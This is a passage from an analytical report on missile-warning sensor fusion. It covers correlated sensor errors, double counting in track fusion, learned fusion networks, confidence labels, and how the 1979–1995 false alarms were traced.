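The satellite now sends the radar a cue giving a missile's predicted position. The classifier uses the cue as one of its inputs and accepts weaker echoes near that position. If the satellite report is false, the classifier will still accept an echo as a missile in 1 of every 10 cases. After a satellite report, the classifier's likelihood ratio is only 10.

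With the satellite's ratio at 10,000, the correct odds of an attack are 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 per cent. Software that still uses the old ratio of 1,000 will display 91 per cent.

In this example, two physical sensors have reported, and an officer would see both marked as confirmed. But the radar report partly results from the satellite report, so the two together offer much less protection than dual phenomenology is supposed to provide.

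Cueing is normal practice. The SBIRS satellites cue radars and interceptors, according to Aviation Week's *An Exclusive Look At Sbirs And Its Capabilities* (2015). Cueing can help a radar find a faint object sooner by directing its search. A cue that only points the radar at a patch of sky reduces independence less than one that changes which echoes the classifier accepts. There is little public information about which kind of cue the American warning radars use.

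Accepting weaker echoes near a cue is also fine if the system gives the resulting report a ratio of 10. It is a mistake, however, to test the radar without cues and then multiply as if the cue did not exist. Developers could measure the correct ratio by sending the radar software cues from the thousands of past false satellite reports and counting how often it confirms them.

Training can link two sensors even if they never exchange a message. Suppose developers label a large set of old radar echoes, marking an echo "missile" whenever a satellite had reported a launch at the time. If some of those reports were false, the radar classifier will learn to confirm some of the satellite's mistakes, even though it receives only radar data in operation.

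The satellite and radar classifiers can also share a gap in their training. Suppose each wrongly reports an attack for 1 in 1,000 harmless launches of unfamiliar rockets. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 1 in a million of these launches. If developers trained both on the same simulator, which did not include these rockets, the radar classifier might repeat half of the satellite classifier's errors. Both would then be wrong about 1 in 2,000 launches, or 500 times as often. Their errors could also coincide if one large network processed both kinds of data and a faulty update changed how it handled each.

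Blum and Paté-Cornell's model can represent some of this. It includes a variable for the credibility of each source, and all signals from that source depend on it. If one signal turns out to be false, the others from the same source become less believable. A designer could treat a shared training set or network as a source with its own credibility, but would first have to know that the sensors shared it.

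Some dependence between sensors comes from the events they observe rather than from their software. RAND, an American research organisation, gives the example of conventional weapons carried on converted ICBMs, which could produce genuine-seeming launch indications on both satellites and radars. Both sensors would correctly detect a missile, and the mistake would be to take it for a nuclear attack. Suppose that half of the convincing satellite reports in peacetime come from real but harmless launches. Even a perfect radar would confirm that half, so its confirmation of a missile can have a likelihood ratio of no more than 2 in favour of an attack. The radar's trajectory data can still help distinguish an attack, since most harmless missiles are not heading for a defended area.

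Dependence between sensors is difficult to find by examining each one separately. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, shows that two sensors can be independent even if their errors have the same shape, and strongly linked even if the shapes are quite different. Measuring the link requires paired data, meaning the errors that both sensors made on the same events. Even then, comparing one measurement at a time can be misleading. In one of Graf's examples, each sensor makes two measurements, and each measurement from one sensor has a correlation of 0.4 with each measurement from the other. When each sensor's two measurements are added together, the correlation between the two sums is 0.8.

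### Double counting in a fused track

Position estimates raise the same problem. After matching two tracks, a program combines them into one position with one variance. If the errors are independent, it gives each track a weight equal to the inverse of its variance. In one dimension, the formulas for this inverse-variance fusion are

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

x = σ² × (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two positions, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and x and σ² are the fused position and variance. Two tracks with variances of 4 square kilometres give a fused variance of 2, so the typical error falls from 2 kilometres to 1.4.

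Double counting means treating reports that share information as if they were independent. *State Estimation* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which a program fuses an estimate with itself. The estimated position does not change, but the stated variance halves even though the program has received no new information. *State Estimation* also describes two parties that repeatedly send each other their estimates, and a calculation shows how quickly this can lead to errors.

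*Example – two stations that exchange tracks*

Stations A and B each track the same missile with a variance of 4, and their errors are independent. A sends its track to B, which fuses the two tracks and correctly gets a variance of 2.

B sends the fused track back to A. A combines it with its own track, which the fused track already includes, and gets 1.33. A sends this result to B, which gets 0.8, and so on.

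After ten messages and no new measurements, the stated variance is 0.028 square kilometres, which corresponds to a typical error of about 170 metres, but the real typical error is about 1.5 kilometres.

An error like this can spread to later programs. If the next program matches the fused track to a new radar track, the false variance will cause it to reject correct matches and show extra missiles on the display, just as a learned tracker's understated variance would.

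The American network removes the simplest duplicates. According to the 2011 instruction that Hayes analyses, it sends sensor messages over a fast path and also over a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack. The correlation centre keeps a journal of messages and discards the slow copy when it arrives. Discarding the slow copy removes repeats of a single message, but it would not catch a radar track that had started from the satellite's estimate, because that track is a different message from a different sensor.

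Shared information can be harder to notice than a repeated message. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists three ways two data streams can come to share it: they reuse the same map or prior estimate, one already includes measurements from the other, or the same random disturbances affect both. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) adds common process models, where trackers use the same equations to predict movement. For example, two missile trackers might both assume an unpowered ballistic path. If the missile manoeuvres, both predictions will be wrong in the same direction, and their close agreement will make them look precise.

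Engineers can model a correlation if they know its size. If they do not, they can use covariance intersection, which never claims more precision than the tracks justify under any possible correlation. Its formulas in one dimension are

1/σ² = ω/σ₁² + (1 − ω)/σ₂²

x = σ² × (ω × x₁/σ₁² + (1 − ω) × x₂/σ₂²)

The weight ω is between 0 and 1, and the program usually sets it to minimize the fused uncertainty. In Graf's example, two estimates each have a variance of 1. Inverse-variance fusion reduces the variance to 0.5, while covariance intersection with equal weights leaves it at 1.

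The next table compares the methods for two tracks that each have a variance of 4. Both methods place the missile halfway between the two positions, so their results differ only in variance.

| Correlation between the errors | True variance of the fused position | Inverse-variance fusion states | Covariance intersection states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 2 | 4 |
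| 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The safer method, covariance intersection, gives up all the gain from a second independent track in this case. In one dimension, its stated variance is never smaller than that of the better track. It benefits more from a second track when the sensors have different strengths. Suppose a satellite has a variance of 1 from side to side and 16 along the line of sight, while a radar has the reverse. Inverse-variance fusion gives 0.94 in each direction, and covariance intersection gives 1.88. Both are far better than 16, but the safer method's typical error is 41 per cent larger and the area in which the missile might be is twice as large. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes the loss as modest, but it could matter more to a warning centre trying to determine whether a missile will land on a city or a missile field.

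*Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, by Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, proves that, among rules of its kind, covariance intersection gives the smallest safe bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* (2025) extends the result to sensors that each measure only part of an object's state, such as a single satellite that measures direction but not distance. With three or more estimates, covariance intersection is still safe but may not give the smallest bound.

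Split covariance intersection is meant to recover some of the lost precision. It divides each track's error into an independent part and a part that may be correlated, and treats only the second part conservatively. This division is hard to make for a track that has already passed through several programs. *Harmonic Mean Density Fusion in Distributed Tracking* (2024) calls the independent parts "impossible to identify". An alternative from *Principles of Robot Autonomy* is for stations to exchange innovations, the differences between each new measurement and its prediction, instead of complete tracks. Innovations are closer to independent than tracks are, and a log of them would also record what each station had added.

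Covariance intersection guards against understating the position error, but it does not do the same for the probability of an attack. The equivalent rule for odds would raise each likelihood ratio to the power of its weight before multiplying. With equal weights, a ratio of 10,000 from the satellite and 1,000 from the radar would combine to about 3,160, and the probability of an attack would be 0.3 per cent, less than the 1 per cent from the satellite alone. No choice of weights could raise it above 1 per cent. A radar could then never strengthen a good satellite report, and there would be little point in requiring two kinds of sensor. Designers of a warning system therefore have to find out how much dependence there is instead of assuming the worst.

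### Raw data, features, tracks and decisions

The stage at which the system combines its sensor data also affects what an investigator can recover afterwards. The table assumes that the system saves every input to the fusion step.

| What the system combines | What an investigator can recover | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data, such as pixels and radar echoes | Every measurement, so the whole calculation can run again | A separate judgement from each sensor |
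| Features, such as burn time or peak brightness | The features from each sensor | Anything the feature programs ignored |
| Tracks | Each sensor's estimate of position, motion and uncertainty | Rejected detections and details of the signal |
| Decisions, such as "launch" or "no launch" | Which sensors agreed | How strong each sensor's evidence was |

If the system saves only the fused result, none of the second column is available.

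Combining raw data can reveal objects that each sensor would miss. Suppose two satellites observe the same dim object, and each receives a signal 3 times the noise. If the detection threshold is 4 times the noise, neither satellite would report anything alone, and a system that combined only their separate decisions would miss the object. Adding the two signals raises the ratio to √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2, so a system that combines the raw data reports a detection.

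When a detection depends on combining data from two satellites, neither satellite is its source in the ordinary sense. The detection disappears if either one is removed, so a test that removes one satellite at a time would give each full credit. If an officer called one satellite's operators to ask whether they had detected the object, they would truthfully say no.

Raw data from a satellite and a radar is harder to combine, because the satellite measures the plume while the engines burn and the radar usually detects the missile later. There are organisational obstacles too. ISS Tracker's *Fusion engine for missile warning lacks a government dataset* (2026) reports that Devin Elder, a manager at Northrop Grumman, told a conference in March 2026 that agencies "don't necessarily want to share raw data", partly because of classification. An agency that supplies only tracks or decisions keeps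 control of its data, but nobody outside the agency can rerun the calculations that produced them.

Combining tracks is a compromise that suits existing networks, but even tracks often lose detail before anyone combines them. The robots in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* estimate each target's position and velocity but send one another only the position and its uncertainty. A receiving robot therefore cannot determine whether the sender estimated that the target was speeding up or had barely moved.

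A real warning system combines evidence at several of these stages. A ground station may merge data from several satellites into an event report, and a warning centre may then compare that report with a radar track. If the ground station did not save its inputs, the centre may be unable to tell what each satellite contributed, even if it saved every message it received.

### One network from measurements to judgement

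In end-to-end learned fusion, a single network replaces the separate stages. It receives the infrared images and radar echoes, and developers train it only to produce an accurate final answer, such as the probability of an attack. The network does not have to form separate satellite and radar judgements along the way, so there may be none to save.

This design is attractive because the network can learn from combinations of evidence. A faint satellite detection and a faint radar echo may each be weak evidence, but if they fit the same trajectory to within a few seconds, their agreement is strong evidence. However, as with the transformer-based trackers, the network has no separate matching step where an engineer could look up that agreement.

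*Example – evidence that belongs to neither sensor*

A network starts with prior odds of an attack of 1 to 1,000,000. For a particular event, the satellite data alone would multiply the odds by 100 and the radar data alone by 10. Together they should raise the odds to 1 to 1,000.

The network has also learned that this pattern in both sensors at once is typical of an attack, so it multiplies the odds by a further 10,000. This brings the odds of an attack to 10 to 1, a probability of 91 per cent.

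The probability would be 0.01 per cent with only the satellite data and 0.001 per cent with only the radar data. Most of the evidence comes from the combination, and there is no single correct way to divide it between the sensors.

The network may be right to add the factor of 10,000, but the factor depends entirely on the training data, and no physical sensor measured it. This matters to the commander because the answer could be wrong even when both sensors are working perfectly, if the training simulations paired the two patterns more consistently than real events do.

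A network might also come to rely on one sensor. If the satellite data was almost always enough to get the right answer in training, the network could learn to give the radar data very little weight. A diagram of the system would still show both sensors as inputs. The obvious test is to remove one input and see how the output changes, though the network may behave oddly if it never had a missing input in training.

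Chinese research provides the most specific public discussion of this risk. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, review papers by researchers linked to the Chinese military. Several of these papers combine a missile's measured characteristics from multiple sensors into one classification. This method, called feature fusion, often involves machine learning. Richter and Tom argue that fused results can make it harder to trace a detection back to separate kinds of sensor. They also expect that operators with little time to decide may rely on one high-confidence result instead of checking whether two independent systems agree.

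Richter and Tom conclude that China probably lacks a requirement for dual phenomenology. The evidence is thin, because research papers do not show what a warning centre uses, and the centre could run a fused classifier alongside separate assessments. Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusion does not rule out such a requirement and that outsiders can't judge this with high confidence. They would change their view if, for example, they saw evidence of separate algorithms that each assess an attack from one type of sensor. Those algorithms would have to work without cues from each other, or they would have the same weakness as the radar in the earlier example.

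There is still a serious case for fusion, which can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor, keep working if a sensor fails, and detect a missile sooner. Richter and Tom describe dual phenomenology as giving up some of these advantages in return for a second, distinct way of identifying an attack. A country that worries mainly about losing its missiles before it can launch them may prefer fusion.

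### Thresholds and confidence levels

Even a system that keeps its sensors separate loses information when it turns a score into a label, because the next program or officer receives the same label for every score above the threshold.

*Example – a strong report and a weak one with the same label*

A satellite classifier produces weak and strong reports. A weak report occurs in 10 per cent of attacks and in 1 of every 1,000 cases without an attack, so its likelihood ratio is 100. A strong report occurs in the other 90 per cent of attacks and in 1 of every 100,000 cases without one, so its ratio is 90,000.

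The message format has only one label, "launch", for both. A program that receives the label has to use the average ratio, about 990.

The prior odds of an attack are 1 to 1,000,000, and a radar report with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 follows the satellite report. The program calculates a 50 per cent probability of an attack whether the satellite report was weak or strong. The correct probability is 9 per cent if it was weak and 99 per cent if it was strong.

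The program's 50 per cent is correct as an average over many events but is a poor guide to any single event. Nobody can improve it later unless the ground station has saved the original score.

The final assessment may reduce the result again, to a level such as "high confidence". If that label covers every probability above 90 per cent, it includes odds of 10 to 1 and of 10,000 to 1. Removing a source with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would lower the probability to 1 per cent in the first case, but only to 91 per cent in the second. The commander cannot tell from the label whether the warning would still hold without a doubtful source.

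A confidence level can also hide which kinds of evidence agreed. In Marsh's account, high confidence required more than one family of sensors. Blair described a different rule, quoted in *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War"* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013). He said NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two were enough for high confidence. The same label could therefore mean satellite and radar, satellite and intelligence, or radar and intelligence, and only the first pair is dual phenomenology.

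Barrett and colleagues compare intelligence to a prior estimate of the probability of attack, which the system combines with satellite and radar data. This makes it different from a third sensor. During a crisis, the estimate is high before any sensor reports anything. Under the rule Blair described, one false alarm from one sensor would then have been enough for high confidence.

Blair also said that NORAD could count an unexplained sensor outage during a crisis as a positive indication of attack, because sabotage or jamming might have caused it. Taken literally, these rules allowed a high-confidence assessment based on intelligence and a broken sensor, with no report of a missile.

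## What past false alarms show about tracing a warning

Officers can reject a false warning without knowing what caused it. If a screen shows 200 missiles and working sensors that should have detected them have not, the warning is almost certainly false. Tracing the warning means finding the circuit, program or person that produced it. In the best-documented American false alarms, officers rejected the warning within minutes, but investigators took days or months to trace it and sometimes failed.

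The table covers four well-known cases and a lesser-known pair from March 1980, when people knew the source almost at once.

| Date | What the display showed | What had produced it | What people could check it against | Cause known when they rejected it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | About 1,400 missiles | Test data in the live system | Satellites and radars | No |
| 5 and 6 March 1980 | Simulated data marked as real | A matching error and a wrong switch setting | Staff who knew about the tests | Yes |
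| 3 and 6 June 1980 | Changing numbers, up to 2,020 missiles | A faulty chip in a communications device | Satellites, radars and NORAD's own screen | No, though engineers were looking for it on 6 June |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American launches | Probably sunlight on clouds | Ground radars, but only after some minutes | No |
| 25 January 1995 | What looked like the start of an American attack | A research rocket from Norway | The rocket's later path, or Norway itself | Unclear |

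### Test data at NORAD, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, the screens in Cheyenne Mountain showed a mass attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). A test scenario had entered the live warning display, and the system automatically sent it to other command centres. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a real one.

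The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Because some sensor data also went directly to Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, officers there noticed the conflict in less than a minute. A threat assessment conference rejected the warning within six minutes of the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting from when the test data appeared. In the meantime, ten fighters had taken off, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him.

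Finding out how the test data had entered the live system was much harder. NORAD set up a review board, like those that investigate aircraft accidents, and it worked on the question for four months. In March 1980 NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault in a device called the Message Generator Recorder. He did not know whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

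Later accounts are more definite about the cause than the investigation was. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* blames a technician who put a training tape into the computer. The National Security Archive calls the tape story a distortion, because the scenario came from software that was testing NORAD's computers at the time. Smith, in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, blames testers who ran the scenario on the operational system instead of the backup. Smith also writes that command centres notified the president, but the declassified papers contradict this, and Senator Hart later asked NORAD why nobody had told the president.

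After the alarm, the Pentagon banned connecting the test computer to the main system without advance notice to everyone concerned. *NORAD False Events* (1980), a set of Joint Chiefs of Staff memos, describes two incidents the following March that showed how much such notice could help. On 5 March the computer at a Pave Paws radar that was not yet in service identified a simulated target as real. The next day a wrongly set switch caused a satellite ground station in Australia to send out test data as real. Participants in the second test had received 72 hours' notice, and lights in NORAD's command post showed that a test was in progress. Staff recognised both errors quickly, and no military forces reacted.

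Even so, two memos from 7 March give different accounts of who caused the switch to be set wrongly. The Joint Staff's draft attributes the error to the operator in Australia, while William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, wrote that an operator at Buckley had given Australia the wrong order. Everyone knew which switch had caused the problem, but they did not agree on whether to correct the instructions or the way people followed them.

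### The faulty chip, June 1980

At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on nuclear forces, reconstructs the next half hour from declassified records in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). Some times in the records differ by a minute or so.

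| Minutes after the first display | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 | Strategic Air Command sends bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 6 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon convenes a missile display conference, and a screen soon shows 220 ICBMs that have supposedly already landed |
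| 24 | The Pentagon convenes a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 32 | The conference ends |

According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. Officers gave three reasons: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers fit no pattern they would expect in an attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The officers did not need to know which component was faulty to reason this way.

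The incident nevertheless lasted half an hour. Hart and Goldwater explain that the display conference continued while the command posts tried to find the source of the data. The duty officer at the Pentagon then called the higher-level conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation too generous and sees no good reason for holding either conference. The higher-level conference led the Pacific Command to launch an aircraft, which stayed in the air for several hours.

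*False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), Brown's memo to Carter of 7 June, explains that NORAD's own screen never showed the false missiles because it received its data by a different route. The fault therefore had to be between NORAD's main computer and the other command posts. In November 1979, by contrast, the false attack had also appeared on NORAD's screen. In June 1980, though, NORAD's staff could not look at the false messages themselves because NORAD had no display of what it was sending out.

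To find the fault, engineers restored the computers to their 3 June configuration and tried to reproduce the error. They also installed a program to stop it from reaching the command posts, but when the error returned on 6 June, the program failed. Strategic Air Command again sent crews to start their engines. The display conference ended four minutes after the first false display, but Strategic Air Command continued its alert for another 13 minutes. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) confirms that the second alarm did not escalate to a threat assessment conference.

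By 7 June Brown could tell Carter that the errors came from a small computer that converted NORAD's warning data into messages. NORAD constantly sent messages to check its communication lines. These had the same format as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles, and the faulty computer replaced some of the zeros with 2s. A similar error had lasted six seconds on 28 May.

A week later a task force suspected a single 46-cent chip, but in July Brown reported that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again. Hart and Goldwater's October report lists a Ford Aerospace study that identified the chip as the cause, while several laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins. Podvig points out that a chip fault that put 2s in place of zeros does not quite account for the 9,000 missiles shown on one screen on 28 May, or the 6 shown on another on 6 June.

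An intermittent fault can easily escape a test. The error appeared on three days in a ten-day period. If it occurred at random at that rate, a one-day test would have about a 74 per cent chance of missing it, and a week-long test would have about a 12 per cent chance.

The date of one of the best-known stories from this period is uncertain. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that Colonel William Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report first 250 and then 2,200 Soviet missiles. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the call in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980. The 2,200 figure fits the June fault because it contains only 2s and zeros, but 250 does not. Odom had also received a 4 a.m. call in October 1979 about the Oregon radar's false alarm (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone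 Call*, 2022), so some of these memories may combine separate events.

### What changed after 1979 and 1980

The audit in GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) blamed the alarms on procedural errors and on insufficient software checks of outgoing messages. This went further than identifying a chip. Replacing the chip would stop one fault, but any other fault that changed the same zeros could still produce a false attack. The main reforms, from the GAO and Senate reports, were:

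- **A separate test facility.** NORAD built a $16 million copy of its warning computers away from the mountain, so that engineers no longer had to test software on the live system. It had asked for a separate computer before the 1979 alarm, but the request was refused for lack of money.
- **A new format for line checks.** These messages now reported the state of the communication system and no longer contained a space for the number of missiles.
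- **Checks on outgoing messages.** New programs followed each message through its preparation and compared the result with the original data. NORAD also added a redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short code from the message and the receiver calculates it again. If a digit has changed on the way, the codes will usually differ.
- **A display of outgoing messages.** NORAD's staff could now see what the other command posts were receiving, and an alarm sounded whenever the system sent a real warning.
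- **A comparison before bombers reacted.** Strategic Air Command's duty officer had previously alerted crews after any sign of an attack. Under most conditions the officer now had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. A NORAD paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), describes the rule as waiting for either direct sensor data or sufficient confidence from NORAD.

Smith describes another change, a unit that keeps test data away from live systems. The unit now handles about 150 tests and exercises a year, and it reports that none has caused an incident since it was created in 1980.

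These reforms made some faults much easier to trace. If false numbers had appeared at Strategic Air Command after 1980, NORAD could have looked at its outgoing messages and known immediately whether it had sent them. But the message checks only compare what went into a message with what came out, so they cannot detect a mistake in interpreting the sensor data.

In 1985 GAO told Congress that NORAD had addressed the problems behind the earlier false alarms, but that false events continued. It also found that NORAD's computers processed data differently from those at other command posts, which could confuse officers during an attack.

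### The Soviet satellite alarm, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded in a Soviet bunker south of Moscow. The country's new Oko warning satellites had reported one American missile, and reports of four more followed. Intel Today's *On This Day — Stanislav Petrov Saves the World from Nuclear War* (2025) quotes Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, who remembered staring at a red screen with the word "LAUNCH" on it.

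The usual explanation for the alarm is sunlight. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) calculated that the sun, the satellite then on watch and a missile field in Montana were in line when the alarm sounded. High clouds could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor. The satellite's shallow viewing angle normally helped remove background light, but in this case it made the reflection stronger. They call this explanation a guess. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently added a backup satellite in a different orbit that viewed the same fields from another angle, which fits the explanation.

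If sunlight on clouds explains the five reports, they had a single cause. The number of reported launches would have risen as the sunlight caught different clouds, and treating each new report as confirmation of the last would have been double counting.

Petrov also had less to check the warning against than the Americans did. Forden and colleagues estimate that Soviet radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites. For roughly the first 15 minutes after a launch, the radars would have detected nothing even in a real attack. Physics Today notes that they showed nothing unusual, but early in the alarm this didn't indicate whether the attack was real. In 1979 and 1980, by contrast, the American satellites should already have detected the missiles shown on the screens if they had been real.

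Petrov decided that the alarm was false mainly because he did not believe anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new Oko satellites. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time improving Oko's programs, and the system had entered service before it was fully ready. He did not know what had caused the alarm, but he knew far more than most duty officers would about the program that had produced it. That knowledge was a better safeguard than his argument about the number of missiles, since a real attack could also begin with a few.

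He believed that the investigators tried to make him a scapegoat, blaming human error instead of admitting that the equipment had faults. If so, the people looking for the cause had a reason to prefer human error as the explanation.

Accounts disagree about whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) presents him as the man who may have saved the world. Others argue that Soviet forces planned to launch only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and that several higher command centres would have examined the warning first. Forden and colleagues consider it unclear who had what launch authority at the time. They think the computers may have sent the warning to the General Staff automatically, in which case others would have made the decision, with Petrov's judgement as one input.

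### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a large research rocket launched from the coast of Norway. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that the rocket looked like the first phase of an American attack. President Boris Yeltsin said the launch had led him to activate Russia's mobile nuclear command system.

The radars had correctly detected a rocket, so there was no faulty part for an engineer to find. The mistake was in what people thought the rocket might be. American officers had faced a similar problem in March 1980, when they convened a threat assessment conference because one of four Soviet training missiles appeared to be heading for the United States.

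The quickest way to trace such a warning is to ask who launched the rocket. A notice from the launching country can answer this if it reaches the radar operators. A learned classifier could make the problem worse if its training data contained nothing like the new rocket.

People still disagree about how dangerous the episode was. Yeltsin's statement is evidence that the warning reached him, but it is his own account, and activating a command system is a much smaller step than ordering a launch.

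### Why rejecting a warning may be enough, and when it is not

These cases support a serious argument against overstating the importance of source attribution. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that human safeguards would catch all false alerts "no matter how they are generated". Hart and Goldwater likewise concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people had evaluated the false data correctly. A rule that officers had to know the cause before rejecting a warning would have been dangerous, because in 1979 they would have had to wait more than four months to learn it.

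Brown's claim about every false alert goes further than the evidence. The American alarms happened in peacetime, when officers could check the screens against working sensors. According to the National Security Archive, Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, warned that officers might have reacted more dangerously if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles then or if political tensions had been worse. Brown's memo of 13 June was also partly advice on how to answer public questions. Six days earlier, he had told Carter that the incidents weakened his confidence in the computer system and that he wanted to make sure repeated false alarms did not lead people to ignore a real one.

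Hart and Goldwater also asked whether officers could have dealt with a real attack that began just after a burst of false data. In that situation, it would matter a great deal whether anyone had traced the earlier fault.

*Example – the next warning after an unexplained fault*

On Monday a warning centre rejects a false alarm but does not find the cause. On Thursday a satellite and a radar both report an attack. As in an earlier example, the prior odds are 1 to 1,000,000, and the likelihood ratios are 10,000 for the satellite report and 1,000 for the radar report.

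If Monday's fault was in a device that had nothing to do with either report, the probability of an attack is 91 per cent. If it was in the satellite's software and made the satellite's report worthless, the probability is 0.1 per cent. If it was in the radar's software, the probability is 1 per cent.

The commander cannot choose between these figures without knowing where the fault was. The centre was right to reject Monday's alarm, but it still needs to know what caused that alarm in order to interpret Thursday's.

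### How a learned error would differ

If a learned program at a satellite ground station wrongly reported 20 launches, the officers' reasons for rejecting the June 1980 warning would help much less.

Their best reason was that the sensors had detected nothing. Here, the learned program produces the display of satellite data, so the display would show 20 launches. The radars could still contradict it, but only later, and only if their software did not rely on the satellite's report.

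A false warning from a program trained on realistic launches is also more likely to contain plausible times, places and directions than one from a faulty chip, which produced attacks that changed from 2 missiles to 200 and then to 2,020. The 1979 alarm is a closer parallel, because it came from test data that engineers had designed to resemble an attack. Staff did not immediately recognise that alarm as false, and its conflict with the sensor data exposed the error. With a trained program, the command posts might not disagree with one another, because they could all receive the same output.

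In June 1980, an officer at Strategic Air Command could telephone NORAD for help, because the staff there had a separate screen. Podvig argues that if AI had produced the assessment on the officer's screen, the call might not have helped, because NORAD might not have known how the program had reached its result. But he doubts that AI makes a fundamental difference, and thinks the design of the warning network and the assumptions behind its procedures matter more. The events of 6 June support this view. Crews started their engines again because their instructions required it, even though the same fault had caused a false alarm three days earlier.

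The 1983 alarm also shows that a system without machine learning can make a plausible error. If the sunlight explanation is correct, the satellite measured real infrared light and a computer misclassified it as a missile. The error depended on the positions of the sun, the clouds and the satellite, so a test a few hours later might have found nothing wrong. A learned program can fail in the same way when it receives an unusual combination of inputs.

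A learned program's error could be easier to trace than the faulty chip in one respect, because engineers can usually reproduce it if a ground station has saved the original measurements and the exact version of the program. NORAD could not make the chip fail again in July 1980. Once engineers have reproduced the error, they can test each program in the chain to find where it first appeared, even if they cannot explain why the learned program made it.

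A learned program is harder to repair than a computer with a bad chip. A technician can replace the chip and expect the rest of the computer to work as before. Retraining a learned program may correct the known error but change how the program classifies other events, including real launches. NORAD also had a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, which it used while engineers looked for the fault. Switching to a backup will not help if the backup contains a program trained on the same faulty data.

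## Whether people weigh sources correctly when they can see them

Even if a warning display named the program behind each report and gave its error rate, officers could still give a report too much or too little weight. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer one's own judgement to a machine's output, even when the machine is more accurate. Researchers have looked for both in military identification tasks, but the participants were soldiers, cadets and members of the public rather than missile warning crews.

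### Telling people how an aid performs

Canadian defence researchers tested an automated detector that points out targets to a soldier, who then decides when to shoot. The detector could be biased towards reporting targets too readily or too rarely. Justin Hollands, who worked on the project, said in Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* that people who knew about the bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. They also found targets much better with the detector than without it, whichever way it was biased.

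Whether it is sensible to follow a detector with a known bias depends on whether it has just raised an alert. A sensitive detector might catch 99 per cent of targets but also flag 30 per cent of harmless objects. Its alert multiplies the odds of a target by only 3.3 (the likelihood ratio), while its silence divides them by 70. A cautious detector might catch 70 per cent of targets and flag 1 per cent of harmless objects. Its alert multiplies the odds by 70, while its silence divides them by only 3.3. Both detectors are right 84.5 per cent of the time when targets and harmless objects are equally common, so a display that gave only this figure would not help an officer decide how to treat an alert.

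A display can instead show how sure the software is about each case. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) tested this on active-duty American soldiers in virtual reality. A figure walked towards the soldier, who had to decide from its camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy. In some rounds the soldier saw only a box around the figure. In others, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box also showed the software's estimate of the threat, and this estimate became more accurate as the figure came closer.

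The researchers analysed data from 29 soldiers and found little evidence that the estimates changed the overall error rate, but they did find a change in the kind of error. The table covers figures with unmixed camouflage, the easiest to tell apart.

| Starting distance and display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 metres, box only | 10% | 34% |
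| 50 metres, box and dots | 5% | 28% |
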